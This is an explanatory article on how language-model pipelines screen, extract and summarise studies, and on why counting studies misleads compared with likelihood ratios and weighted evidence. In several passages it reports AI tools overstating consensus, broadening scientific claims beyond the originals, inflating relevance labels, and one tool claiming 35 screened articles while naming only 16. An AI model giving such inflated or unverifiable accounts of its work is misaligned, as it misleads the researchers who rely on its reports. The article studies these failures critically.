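# Counting Studies and Weighing Evidence in Automated Synthesis

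## How many studies become one sentence

Automated evidence synthesis uses software to find the studies that bear on a question, draw a finding from each and report what they show together. Researchers have long done this work by hand in systematic reviews, which set in advance how to search and which studies to include. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, estimate that a traditional review takes about 1,100 hours of work and 67 weeks. The literature also keeps growing. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, count 3.9 million scientific publications in 2025. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose, now do much of the reading.

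Automated synthesis often gives the reader a single sentence, such as "most studies agree that the treatment works". Such a sentence is a tally. It reports evidence by the number or share of sources on each side, a method statisticians call vote counting. A tally is easy to understand and is a fair guide for some questions. It misleads for others, because one study can carry far more information than another, and because a single sound exception can overturn some claims no matter how many sources support them. Whether a tally reflects what the evidence supports depends on how the software produces the sentence and what sort of claim the sentence makes.

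### From search to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general-purpose deep research agent as a language model that can take three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. The agent collects pages into a pool of evidence and writes a report from it. Systems for scientific literature do the same with more steps in between.

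An automated synthesis begins with a deliberately broad search. Li and colleagues retrieved 14,595 publications on machine learning in concrete research, and in some reviews fewer than one hit in a hundred is relevant. A language model then screens the hits by comparing each title and abstract with a list of criteria. At the speed and price that Li and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, screening 10,000 records would take about three and a half minutes and cost about $41, while a person reading two abstracts a minute would need 83 hours. They scored each model by averaging the share of relevant studies it kept and the share of irrelevant ones it rejected, and seven of the eleven models scored above 0.90 on all three topics tested.

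Wrongly discarding a paper during screening is much worse than wrongly keeping one. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a system for research groups that retrieves about 100 candidate papers and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. Keeping a useless paper wastes one reading, but if the screener discards the paper that holds the answer, nothing in the final document shows that it is missing. The designers therefore set the screener to keep papers when in doubt and to log every rejection.

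The next step, extraction, reduces each study to a finding. In Munin, a finding is a record with fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question it answers. Lin and Yeh's system, built for medical reviews, extracts the number of participants, the size of the effect and its margin of error. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compared automated extraction with human researchers' work on a digital health review. Precision and recall were both above 0.8, meaning that more than four in five of the software's entries were right and that it found more than four in five of the entries it should have. If the record leaves something out, such as the size of the study, later stages cannot use it unless they go back to the paper.

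The system must then combine several findings into one, and the rule it follows, stated or implicit, is the merging rule. Lin and Yeh's system passes its numbers to a statistics program, which computes a combined effect. Most systems write prose instead. Munin groups its notes by sub-question, drafts a section from each group and joins the sections into a document. Fischer and colleagues identify three steps in this process where information can be lost: from quotation to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. They also warn that a model drafting one section at a time may never receive two papers with contradictory values together. Munin therefore compares the values in its notes mechanically and flags any conflict.

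Language models can also summarise summaries. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), they summarised the medical claims in each narrow category, then summarised the results, and continued upwards until one text remained. Human experts writing systematic reviews work in a similar order.

Some products display the tally itself. *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025) reviews Consensus, an academic search tool with a "Consensus Meter". For a question about whether certain personality traits influence career success, the meter counted 16 papers (94%) as "yes" and one as mixed. Tay also documents a longer search in which the software found 1,047 hits and kept 50. A percentage on the meter describes only the papers left after such a selection.

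Errors can accumulate from stage to stage. Lin and Yeh calculate that ten stages, each 95% accurate, would yield a correct result only about 60% of the time if errors were independent and nobody corrected them. They consider that figure much too low for their own system, because people check its work at five points and its statistical stage does not rely on a language model.

### Why the reading goes in layers

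A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two ways to summarise a text that exceeds the window. In hierarchical merging, the software cuts the text into chunks, summarises each one and merges the summaries. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it as each chunk arrives. The research agent in *QUEST* (2026) uses the second method. When its window is nearly full, a model condenses everything so far into a structured summary, with a separate place for claims that other sources contradict, and the agent continues from that summary in an otherwise empty window. A layer is a round of summarising whose outputs become the inputs of the next round.

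Context windows have grown a great deal. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of November 2026, has a window of one million tokens. Fischer and colleagues give the length of a scientific paper as 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, so such a window holds roughly 28 to 66 papers and still cannot fit three hundred.

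Designers often split the reading even when everything would fit, and some of their reasons are stronger than others. One reason is that models become less reliable on long inputs. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that summarises the summaries of a paper's subsections, on the view that models tend to overlook details in long texts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as retrieval and reasoning. Extending the range of input lengths from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average, and by between 8.5% and 60.5% depending on the model. Part of that fall occurred because the test cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. The benchmark also leaves out open-ended summarising, which is hard to score.

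*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) offers evidence against this worry. It tested GPT-5.5 on reasoning puzzles padded with irrelevant problems, and accuracy fell only from 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens to 42.0% at about 790,000, a difference that could be due to chance. But solving a puzzle amid padding is an easier test of attention than noticing one discordant result among sixty papers, so the finding doesn't rule out the problem.

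A better-supported reason is a source's position in the input. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, directly or through one or two intermediate layers. In the direct summaries, four of the five models represented speakers from the middle of a debate less faithfully, and some of these speakers were missing altogether. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention made no significant difference to this bias, but adding one layer reduced it and adding two reduced it further. The effect of layering may depend on the material, since an earlier study the paper cites found that it helped with scientific publications but did harm in every other domain covered.

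*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gave each document its own agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) and had another model merge the agents' findings. On 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, this cost 38% as much as putting all the documents into one context window, but scored lower, 58.1 out of 100 against 68.0. These differences can't be attributed to splitting alone, because the agents also ran on a cheaper model and saw only passages that a search had selected. The experiment also didn't test repeated merging, because the findings always fitted into a single merge.

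Splitting the work does not always save tokens, either. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent whose subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and return condensed findings. This system searched more broadly and quickly than a single agent and beat it by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks, but such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

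### What one study contributes

Suppose 100 patients receive a drug and another 100 receive a placebo. Sixty recover in the first group and fifty in the second. The study's result is the measured effect, a difference of 10 percentage points, together with its uncertainty, a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

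A difference is statistically significant if chance alone could not easily have produced it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and by convention researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Here it is about 0.15, so the difference is not significant. With the same recovery rates but 400 patients in each group, it would be about 0.004, and the difference would be significant only because the trial had more data. A significant effect can still be too small to matter, as the American Statistical Association stressed in a 2016 statement that *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* discusses.

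Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. If the drug raises recovery from 50% to 60%, the trial with 100 patients per group has a power of about 30%, and the one with 400 per group about 80%. Most trials of the smaller size would miss this effect, which is one reason counting significant results can give the wrong answer.

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20% probability of being true has odds of 1 to 4.

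The likelihood ratio states how far a result should move those odds. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the larger trial yields a significant difference. That outcome had a probability of 0.80 if the drug works as described and 0.05 if it does nothing, so the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. Multiplying the earlier odds by 16 turns 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%:

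odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists also use the likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* divides the share of same-source pairs on which examiners reach a given verdict by the share of different-source pairs on which they reach it. A ratio of 1 favours neither side, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* identifies the likelihood ratio as the part of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, that carries the evidence from the experiment. A p-value alone cannot do this because it describes only what would happen if the drug did nothing.

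### Four kinds of claim

Even with good numbers for each study, "most sources agree" has no fixed meaning until the reader knows what they agree on.

A universal claim, such as "this drug never causes liver failure", is a claim about every case. Even if 300 trials all recorded no liver failure, they may have had little chance of detecting it. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 100,000, there is about a three in four chance that 300 trials of 100 patients each would include no cases. A single confirmed case makes the claim false, regardless of what the other trials recorded.

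"The drug has caused liver failure at least once" is an existential claim, so one well-documented case establishes it, and the same 300 trials are hardly any evidence against it. A tally of 300 to 1 would be useful for showing how rarely researchers came across a case, but the claim is not about frequency.

An average claim, such as "on the whole the drug helps", can be true even if some patients get worse and some trials come out negative. The number of studies on each side matters, but so do their size and design. Tay gives an example from Consensus about whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter showed seven studies for "yes", two for "possibly", four with mixed results and four for "no". None of the seven belonged to the tool's top tier of evidence, which consists of randomised trials (in which chance decides who gets the training), systematic reviews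 and meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several studies). The top-tier studies were among the more negative ones, and Tay concludes that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect, although "yes" was the most common answer.

A generic claim such as "birds fly" describes a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members fit the description, so penguins do not refute it. A generic claim does not have to be true of most members either. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do and they make up fewer than half of all ducks. Agreement on a generic claim can therefore hide disagreement about how often it holds, or for whom.

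Language models tend to turn findings into loose claims of this kind. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Changing a few words is enough to broaden a claim. If "sixty of 100 adults in this trial recovered" becomes "the drug helps patients recover", a later layer then counts the trial as a vote for a claim it never tested.

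## What a count of studies can show

Researchers counted studies long before software did. Richard Light and Paul Smith, who were mainly criticising the method, gave its standard description in *Accumulating Evidence* (1971), an article on contradictory findings in education research. A reviewer collects every study of a relationship, such as the one between class size and test scores, and sorts the results into three groups: significantly positive, significantly negative, and not significant. The reviewer then takes the largest group as the best estimate of the true relationship.

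Vote counting requires only each study's conclusion. It therefore works on papers that report little else, and it suits software that has already reduced each paper to a one-line summary. But a result of "not significant" may mean that the treatment does nothing or that the study was too small to detect an effect.

### How more studies can make the answer worse

The errors of small studies may not cancel out as more of them are counted. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in *Vote-Counting Methods in Research Synthesis* (1980) that when power is low, the probability that a count of significant results detects a real effect falls towards zero as the number of studies grows.

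The binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin flips, is enough to derive this. Take the drug that raises recovery from 50% to 60%, and suppose that researchers run many independent trials with 100 patients per group. Each trial has a power of about 0.3, so it behaves like a coin that lands on "significant" 30% of the time. The probability of exactly k significant results among n trials is

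P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With ten trials, a majority means six or more significant results. The probability of exactly six is 0.037 and of exactly seven 0.009, and with the tiny terms for eight, nine and ten the total comes to 0.047. The table gives the same sum for larger sets, and for trials with 400 patients per group, whose power is about 0.8.

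| Number of trials | Chance of a significant majority, power 0.3 | Chance of a significant majority, power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.967 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.0009 | above 0.9999 |

As trials accumulate, the share of significant results settles at the power of the trials. If power is 30%, the share among ten trials typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points, so it occasionally passes 50%. Among fifty trials it typically differs by only about 6 points and almost never passes 50%. More trials therefore make the reviewer more certain of a number that measures how big the trials were and is little guide to whether the drug works. With enough trials, a rule that requires a majority of significant results will almost always miss a real effect if power is below one half. A rule that requires only a third of the results to be significant has the same problem when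 power is below one third.

Those ten trials, with 100 patients per group, include 2,000 people in total. A single trial of that size would detect the ten-point difference more than 99% of the time. Counting studies loses this information because it reduces each small trial to a separate verdict before combining them.

A count also encourages readers to misinterpret mixed results. The most likely outcome of the ten trials is three significant results and seven non-significant ones, which a summary would probably report as "most trials found no effect". But if the drug did nothing, only about 2.5% of trials would show a significant difference in its favour, since the usual 5% error rate is split between the two directions. Fewer than two in a thousand sets of ten trials would then include three or more such results. Three out of ten is therefore good evidence that the drug works, unless many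 disappointing trials went unpublished.

### Counting directions instead

In the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, McKenzie and Brennan's chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (2024) classifies vote counting based on statistical significance as unacceptable. McKenzie and Brennan point out that if two studies find the same effect but only one has enough participants to make it significant, the count records one success and one failure. They also cite a 1998 version of the vanishing-power result by Hedges and Jack Vevea. They reject subjective rules too, and criticise a review that sorted results by significance where a study reported it and otherwise called any effect above 10% beneficial or detrimental.

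Reviewers may count the direction of effects as a fallback. They note only whether each study's estimate favours the treatment or the comparison, ignoring the estimate's size and statistical significance. If the treatment has no effect, the estimates should fall on either side about equally often, like fair coin flips. The sign test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

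A direction count avoids the failure that Hedges and Olkin described. As long as the studies' errors are symmetrical, even a small real effect makes each study more likely to point in the right direction than the wrong one, so adding studies helps. In the drug example, a trial with 100 patients per group points the right way about 92% of the time. Among ten such trials, a majority almost always favours the drug, and the sign test is significant roughly 80% of the time. Counting significant results gives the right majority only about 5% of the time. The direction count discards less information, but it still does worse than the single large trial.

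For that reason the handbook recommends a meta-analysis wherever the data permit one. A reviewer can still give the median and range of effects reported without their uncertainty, or combine exact p-values if the studies report them. McKenzie and Brennan note that a direction count is less powerful than combining p-values, and they recommend a direction count when studies report only a direction or measure their outcomes in incompatible ways.

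### What "10 of 12" leaves out

The handbook gives an example with invented data. Fifteen randomised trials compare midwife-led care with other models of maternity care and measure women's satisfaction. Three don't give a direction of effect. Of the other twelve, ten (83%) favour midwife-led care.

Twelve coin flips can fall in 4,096 ways, and 79 of those contain ten or more heads, a probability of 0.019. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives P = 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the share of effects favouring midwife-led care is 55% to 95%, so even this fairly one-sided count is compatible with a narrow majority.

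The handbook also gives the detailed results behind the count, so a reader can see what the count leaves out, starting with the size of the effect. An odds ratio compares the odds of being satisfied in the two groups, with values above 1 favouring midwife-led care. In these trials it ranges from 0.8 to 2.3, but a trial with a ratio of 1.1 and a trial with a ratio of 2.3 each count as one trial in favour.

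A count also leaves out each study's precision. The trial with the ratio of 2.3 had 65 participants and another, with a ratio of 1.38, had 1,989, but each counts as one vote.

The count's most serious omission is the quality of the trials. Four of the twelve had a low risk of bias, meaning their design left little room for systematic error, and their odds ratios lie between 0.90 and 1.23. The four trials at high risk of bias have odds ratios between 1.5 and 2.3. The benefit therefore looks largest in the least trustworthy trials, which "10 of 12" does not show. Three of the four better trials favour midwife-led care, but McKenzie and Brennan consider four trials too few for a count to be interpretable.

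Combining the p-values shows the same problem. Across the thirteen trials with usable p-values, the handbook reports strong evidence of a benefit in at least one trial (P < 0.001). But for the three trials at low risk of bias, the combined p-value is 0.314.

A reviewer who counted significant results in these twelve trials would find four favouring midwife-led care and eight inconclusive. "Ten of twelve trials favoured midwife-led care" and "most trials found no significant difference" would both accurately describe the same evidence. McKenzie and Brennan warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are often accidental vote counting, and that readers usually can't tell which rule the writer followed.

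### When directions are all there is

A good defence of direction counts is that the alternative is often worse. Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020), in *The effect direction plot revisited*, report that about half of Cochrane reviews synthesise at least some outcomes in words rather than by meta-analysis. In public health, studies of the same policy may measure coughing at night, wheezing or days off school, with no common scale for averaging them. A reviewer who writes about such studies one by one can give some results more prominence than others without justifying the choice. Counting every direction by a rule fixed in advance at least limits that freedom, and it can include studies that report too little for a meta-analysis.

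Hilton Boon and Thomson applied the method to studies of warmer and more energy-efficient housing. Where one study measured several related outcomes, they recorded a direction only if at least 70% of them agreed, and otherwise marked the study as unclear. Nine of ten studies reported better housing conditions and the tenth was unclear, so the sign test gives P = 0.0039. For general health, five studies were positive, one was negative and one was unclear. "Most studies found an improvement" would be a fair summary, but the sign test gives P = 0.2188, because six coin flips split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

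Respiratory health had the same five-to-one split and the same p-value, but four more studies were unclear. The sign test drops unclear studies, so it treats the two bodies of evidence as identical. Hilton Boon and Thomson give a more extreme hypothetical case, with eight positive studies, one negative and eleven conflicting. The test would use nine of the twenty studies and return a p-value of 0.039, almost the same as in the midwife example, even though more than half the studies had conflicting results.

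They also accept that the test has little power in small sets of studies, where reviewers often want to use it, and they cite an objection that the binomial assumption does not hold for directions from different studies. They advise against using the test where publication bias is likely. If journals publish the encouraging results and researchers shelve the rest, published results are no longer equally likely to point in either direction, even when the treatment does nothing. They suggest showing the whole pattern in a chart with an arrow for each study, sized by the number of participants and coloured by quality. The test then serves mainly to stop readers from reading too much into a few arrows that point up.

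### What gets counted as a study

Before counting, a reviewer has to decide what counts as one vote. The fifteen trials in the midwife example reported 32 satisfaction outcomes, eleven of them from a single trial. If the reviewer counted outcomes, that trial would have eleven votes. The handbook therefore allows one result per study, chosen by a rule written down beforehand. Software that stores a separate record for each finding, as Munin does, needs to group the records by study before counting them.

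A reviewer must also decide whether a paper addresses the question, and current models did this badly in at least one careful test. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools had to build a database with one row per article. A human review had already established that 18 of the articles discussed the plume substantially and the other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

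All three tools correctly labelled the 18 substantial articles. But OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, also labelled 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial (79%), Google's NotebookLM labelled 65 (77%) and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, labelled 34 (40%). A count of the papers that discuss the plume in depth, taken from their databases, would have been 84, 83 and 52 respectively instead of 18.

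Codex and Claude Code made these errors by misjudging how articles used the term. Each tool supplied about a hundred supporting quotations, all of which appeared word for word in the articles. Such a database would pass an automated check of its quotations, but a count made from it could still be several times too high.

The tools then wrote syntheses of the same articles, with instructions to give more weight to analytical studies than to passing mentions and to call something a consensus only if the sources demonstrated one. When asked where the literature agreed, all three expressed more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM described one point as "absolute consensus". One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 paper that first explained the mechanism defines the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer.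 A tool that relies on how often a statement appears can easily repeat a common mistake.

The test covers one topic with one run per tool, and it treats the human classification as correct, although the line between a mention and a discussion is partly a matter of judgement. Even so, whenever a tool disagreed with the human classification, it rated the article as more substantial, so the errors would not cancel out in a total.

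A count also depends on which studies the search finds. Al Kalbani and colleagues also had five tools look for the 102 articles on their own, and the tools found between 7 and 42. When the two coding agents could use a university library login, Codex went from 42 to 82 articles and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Without that login, the five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a count based on their searches would have overrepresented recent work. Gemini Deep Research reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16 of them, so nobody could check the rest.

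Al Kalbani and colleagues also quote a tally about their own subject. In a 2025 review of 37 studies of language models conducting systematic reviews in health research, authors judged the models promising in 54% of studies, neutral in 24% and not promising in 22%. This may be an accurate record of opinion, but it is hard to use. The 54% represents 20 studies, and the confidence interval the handbook recommends for such a share would run from 38% to 69%, so it is uncertain whether a majority would judge the models promising.

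The labels are a bigger problem, because "promising" has no fixed threshold. A model that finds nine out of ten relevant papers might seem promising to a researcher exploring a field and unacceptable to one writing a medical guideline. By the handbook's standards, this count uses a subjective rule. The review is also old enough that its studies tested models well behind today's.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also quote two measurements that are more informative than their tally, because a reader can compare them with the accuracy a particular job requires. One study found that GPT-4 Turbo answered eight specific questions about papers with 86% to 98% accuracy, and another found accuracy from 20% to 88% across three models.

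### Tallies as a product feature

The Consensus Meter shows this kind of count in a standard display. A guide from Clarkson University (2026) gives "Does caffeine improve memory?" as an example of a question that produces this display. The question is short enough that papers can answer different versions of it. One paper may report how students did on a word test after a single strong dose, while another may report on older adults whose coffee drinking was tracked for years.

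Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, describes the meter as essentially vote counting. A study of 50 people counts as much as one of 5,000, and a slight improvement counts as much as a large one. Tay also points out that the software extracts the labels "possibly" and "mixed", which are not conclusions the researchers reported. For most papers behind a paywall, the software has only the title and abstract, so the label depends on what the authors chose to put there.

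It is also unclear which of Cochrane's two categories the meter belongs to. If a paper on caffeine counts as a "no", the researchers may have found that memory got worse, or that it improved by too little to be significant in their sample. A direction count would record the first result as a harm and the second as a benefit. Combining them under "no" repeats the error that Hedges and Olkin analysed, so many small studies of a real effect could be counted as a majority against it.

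Even if we generously assume that the labels record directions, the numbers on a meter are often too small to mean much. The meter for chess training counts seven "yes" papers and four "no" papers, and eleven coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 55% of the time.

Tay does find the meter useful for starting to explore a literature. It shows the study designs and average publication year behind each answer, so a reader may notice that the "no" papers are newer and might have refuted the earlier ones. Unlike the percentage alone, those details can lead the reader to the right papers.

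But the display includes only papers that rank high enough. Consensus orders its results by relevance and by signs of research strength, including citation counts, recency and journal reputation. Tay warns that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the newer papers that refute them. The ranking also favors recent papers, so the net effect is hard to predict. In Tay's long search, 573 papers were still eligible when the software chose its final 50 by an undisclosed method. Any refutation left out of those 50 would not have been counted.

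## How one result can outweigh nine

A tally gives every result the same weight. Likelihood ratios let results differ in strength, and a reader can still combine them into one answer by applying the rule for a single result repeatedly. The odds after the first study become the starting odds for the second, so the likelihood ratios (LR) multiply:

odds after all results = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

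The results must be independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, learning one result would not change the probability of another. If some results depend on each other, an analyst can judge them together and give the group one ratio. In *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, Lazic (2026) suggests doing this for evidence in court.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

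log odds after = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

A result's weight of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weight is positive if the result supports the claim and negative if it counts against it.

### Turing's decibans

The mathematician Alan Turing used such sums to break ciphers in the Second World War. His wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015), illustrates the method with the question of whether a certain man died of heart failure. Turing supposes that one man in five does, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, as do two thirds of heart failure victims but only a quarter of other men, which gives a ratio of 8/3. His father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2.4), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. Turing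 admits that his figures are probably wildly wrong, but the arithmetic is sound.

Turing did this sum in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the starting odds of 1 to 4 score −6. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans (rounded) | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
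| 1.25 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 20 | 99% |
| 1/100 | −20 | 1% |

I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941 and later developed the theory in print. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, says the ban was named after Banbury, the English town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. The idea is older than Turing's work. *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces the likelihood ratio to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good suggests that a deciban is about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest audible difference in loudness.

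### Nine results against one

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and ten independent studies test it. Nine support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The tenth counts against it, with a ratio of 1/100.

1.5⁹ × 1/100 = 38.4 × 0.01 = 0.38

Together, the ten studies lower the odds of the claim from even to 0.38 to 1, a probability of about 28%. In decibans, the first nine contribute 1.76 each, or 15.8 together, and the tenth contributes −20, for a total of −4.2. Counting the studies would show only that 90% of them support the claim.

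Before the tenth study, the reader would have been about 97% sure of the claim. It would take twelve studies like the first nine, counting those nine, to outweigh the tenth and make the claim more likely than not.

Ordinary trials can produce ratios like these. Suppose again that the claim is that a drug raises recovery from 50% to 60%, and the alternative is that it does nothing. A trial with 15 patients per group might report only that more patients recovered on the drug than on the placebo. The probability of that outcome is about 0.64 if the drug works as claimed and 0.43 if it does nothing, so the ratio is 1.5. A trial with 900 patients per group has a power of about 99%. If it finds no significant difference, the ratio is roughly 0.01/0.95, or 1/95. Nine of the small trials have 270 patients in total and the large one has 1,800, so it is unsurprising that the large trial outweighs them.

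A single study can mislead, but a study of a true claim will produce a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower at most 1% of the time, provided the ratio already allows for mistakes in the study itself. This follows from something Turing noticed: if a claim is true, the factor against it (the inverse of the likelihood ratio) averages exactly 1 over all the results a study might produce. If factors of 100 or more against the claim came up more than 1% of the time, they alone would push the average above 1.

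Weights still vary a great deal between repetitions of the same study. Good reports Turing's result that if the weights are normally distributed and average 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a study has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans and the same chance of yielding more than 28. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) found a similarly large spread in a numerical example and recommends checking the spread before making an important decision. If one study determines the conclusion, it is therefore worth repeating.

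Unequal weights also explain why three significant results out of ten trials with 100 patients per group are good evidence for the drug. At a power of about 0.3, a significant result in the drug's favour has a ratio of 0.3/0.025 = 12, or 10.8 decibans, and a non-significant result has 0.7/0.95 = 0.74, or −1.3 decibans. Three significant results and seven non-significant ones add up to 23 decibans, or odds of about 200 to 1 that the drug works as claimed, if all the trials were published. Two significant results out of ten would still give about 12 to 1.

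### When a tally is enough

Counting results loses no information if they are independent and each carries the same weight, whether for or against the claim. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for language models answering multiple-choice questions. When the models are equally accurate and err independently, no method of combining their answers beats a majority vote.

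Even then, the percentage is the wrong number to report. If h results support the claim, k oppose it and each has weight w, the total is

h × w − k × w = (h − k) × w

When results are equally strong, opposing ones cancel, and only the difference between the sides counts. Six results against one and 105 against 100 both leave a margin of five. If each result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, that margin amounts to 8.8 decibans of evidence and raises a 50% probability to about 88%. The share of results in agreement, however, is 86% in the first case and 51% in the second.

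The Marquis de Condorcet found this result in the eighteenth century while studying juries. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, illustrates it with one jury that votes 12 to 0 for guilt and another that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally reliable and vote independently, the second verdict is more likely to be right because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

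List adds that the starting odds matter. Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time, a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the probability of guilt is one in a thousand before the vote, a margin of 17 still leaves guilt slightly less likely than innocence. A court that wants 99% certainty needs a margin of at least 29, so 315 guilty votes are enough in a jury of 600. A rule that requires a fixed percentage of votes can do much worse. If two thirds of these jurors must vote guilty, the chance of convicting a guilty defendant falls towards zero as the jury grows. Counts of significant results from low-powered studies fail for the same reason.

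Most readers will doubt, with good reason, that a split of 105 to 100 is as convincing as one of 6 to 1. If 205 sources are each right 60% of the time, they should split about 123 to 82 in favour of a true claim, or 123 to 82 against a false one. A split as close as 105 to 100 would be rare in either case. It suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong, and perhaps that the claim holds in about half of the settings the sources studied. The arithmetic compares only the two possibilities the analyst supplies. Turing made the same criticism of one of his own examples and warned his readers to allow for theories that nobody had suggested yet.

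For equal margins to carry equal weight, a "yes" and a "no" must also be equally strong evidence. Suppose sources support a true claim 90% of the time but reject a false one only 60% of the time. A vote for the claim then has a ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, or 3.5 decibans, and a vote against it has a ratio of 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, or −7.8 decibans. A 6 to 1 vote gives 13.3 decibans in favour of the claim. A 10 to 5 vote has the same margin but gives 3.7 decibans against the claim, although two thirds of the sources support it. Software that labels papers too generously, as the tools did with the Spanish plume articles, makes a "yes" much weaker evidence than a "no".

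### One good source against three weak ones

If sources differ in accuracy but each is equally accurate on true and false claims, there is a simple rule for weighting their votes. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), where one example is a firm whose three department heads share a goal but may differ in their ability to see how to reach it. A source that is right with probability p should have the weight

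w = log(p/(1 − p))

The formula follows from the likelihood ratio. Such a source supports a true claim with probability p and a false one with probability 1 − p, so a vote in favour has the ratio p/(1 − p). A vote against has the inverse ratio, so its weight is the same with a minus sign. The side with the larger total weight, ignoring sign, wins.

Suppose a source with an accuracy of 0.9 rejects a claim and three sources with an accuracy of 0.6 accept it. The first source has a likelihood ratio of 9, or 9.5 decibans, against the claim. The other three provide 1.76 decibans each in its favor, or 5.3 in total. The net evidence is 4.3 decibans against the claim, which lowers its probability from 50% to 27%. Six of the weaker sources would have to accept the claim to outweigh the better one.

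A simple majority of these four sources, with a coin flip to break ties, is right 75.6% of the time. Following the good source and ignoring the three weak ones is right 90% of the time. The weighted rule is also right 90% of the time, because the three weak votes can never change its decision, although they do change how confident the reader should be. When all four sources agree, they are right 97% of the time. When the three weak ones all disagree with the good one, the good one is right 73% of the time.

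Ai and colleagues give the general condition under which one source outweighs all the rest combined. To outweigh three sources that each have an accuracy of 0.6, a single source needs an accuracy of at least 77% on a question with two possible answers. With four possible answers it needs about 97%, because three independent sources that are wrong would rarely choose the same wrong answer, so the three weak sources would overrule a source with an accuracy of 0.9. The number of possible answers therefore matters as much as the number of sources, and a tally of "yes" and "no" labels does not record how specific the agreement was.

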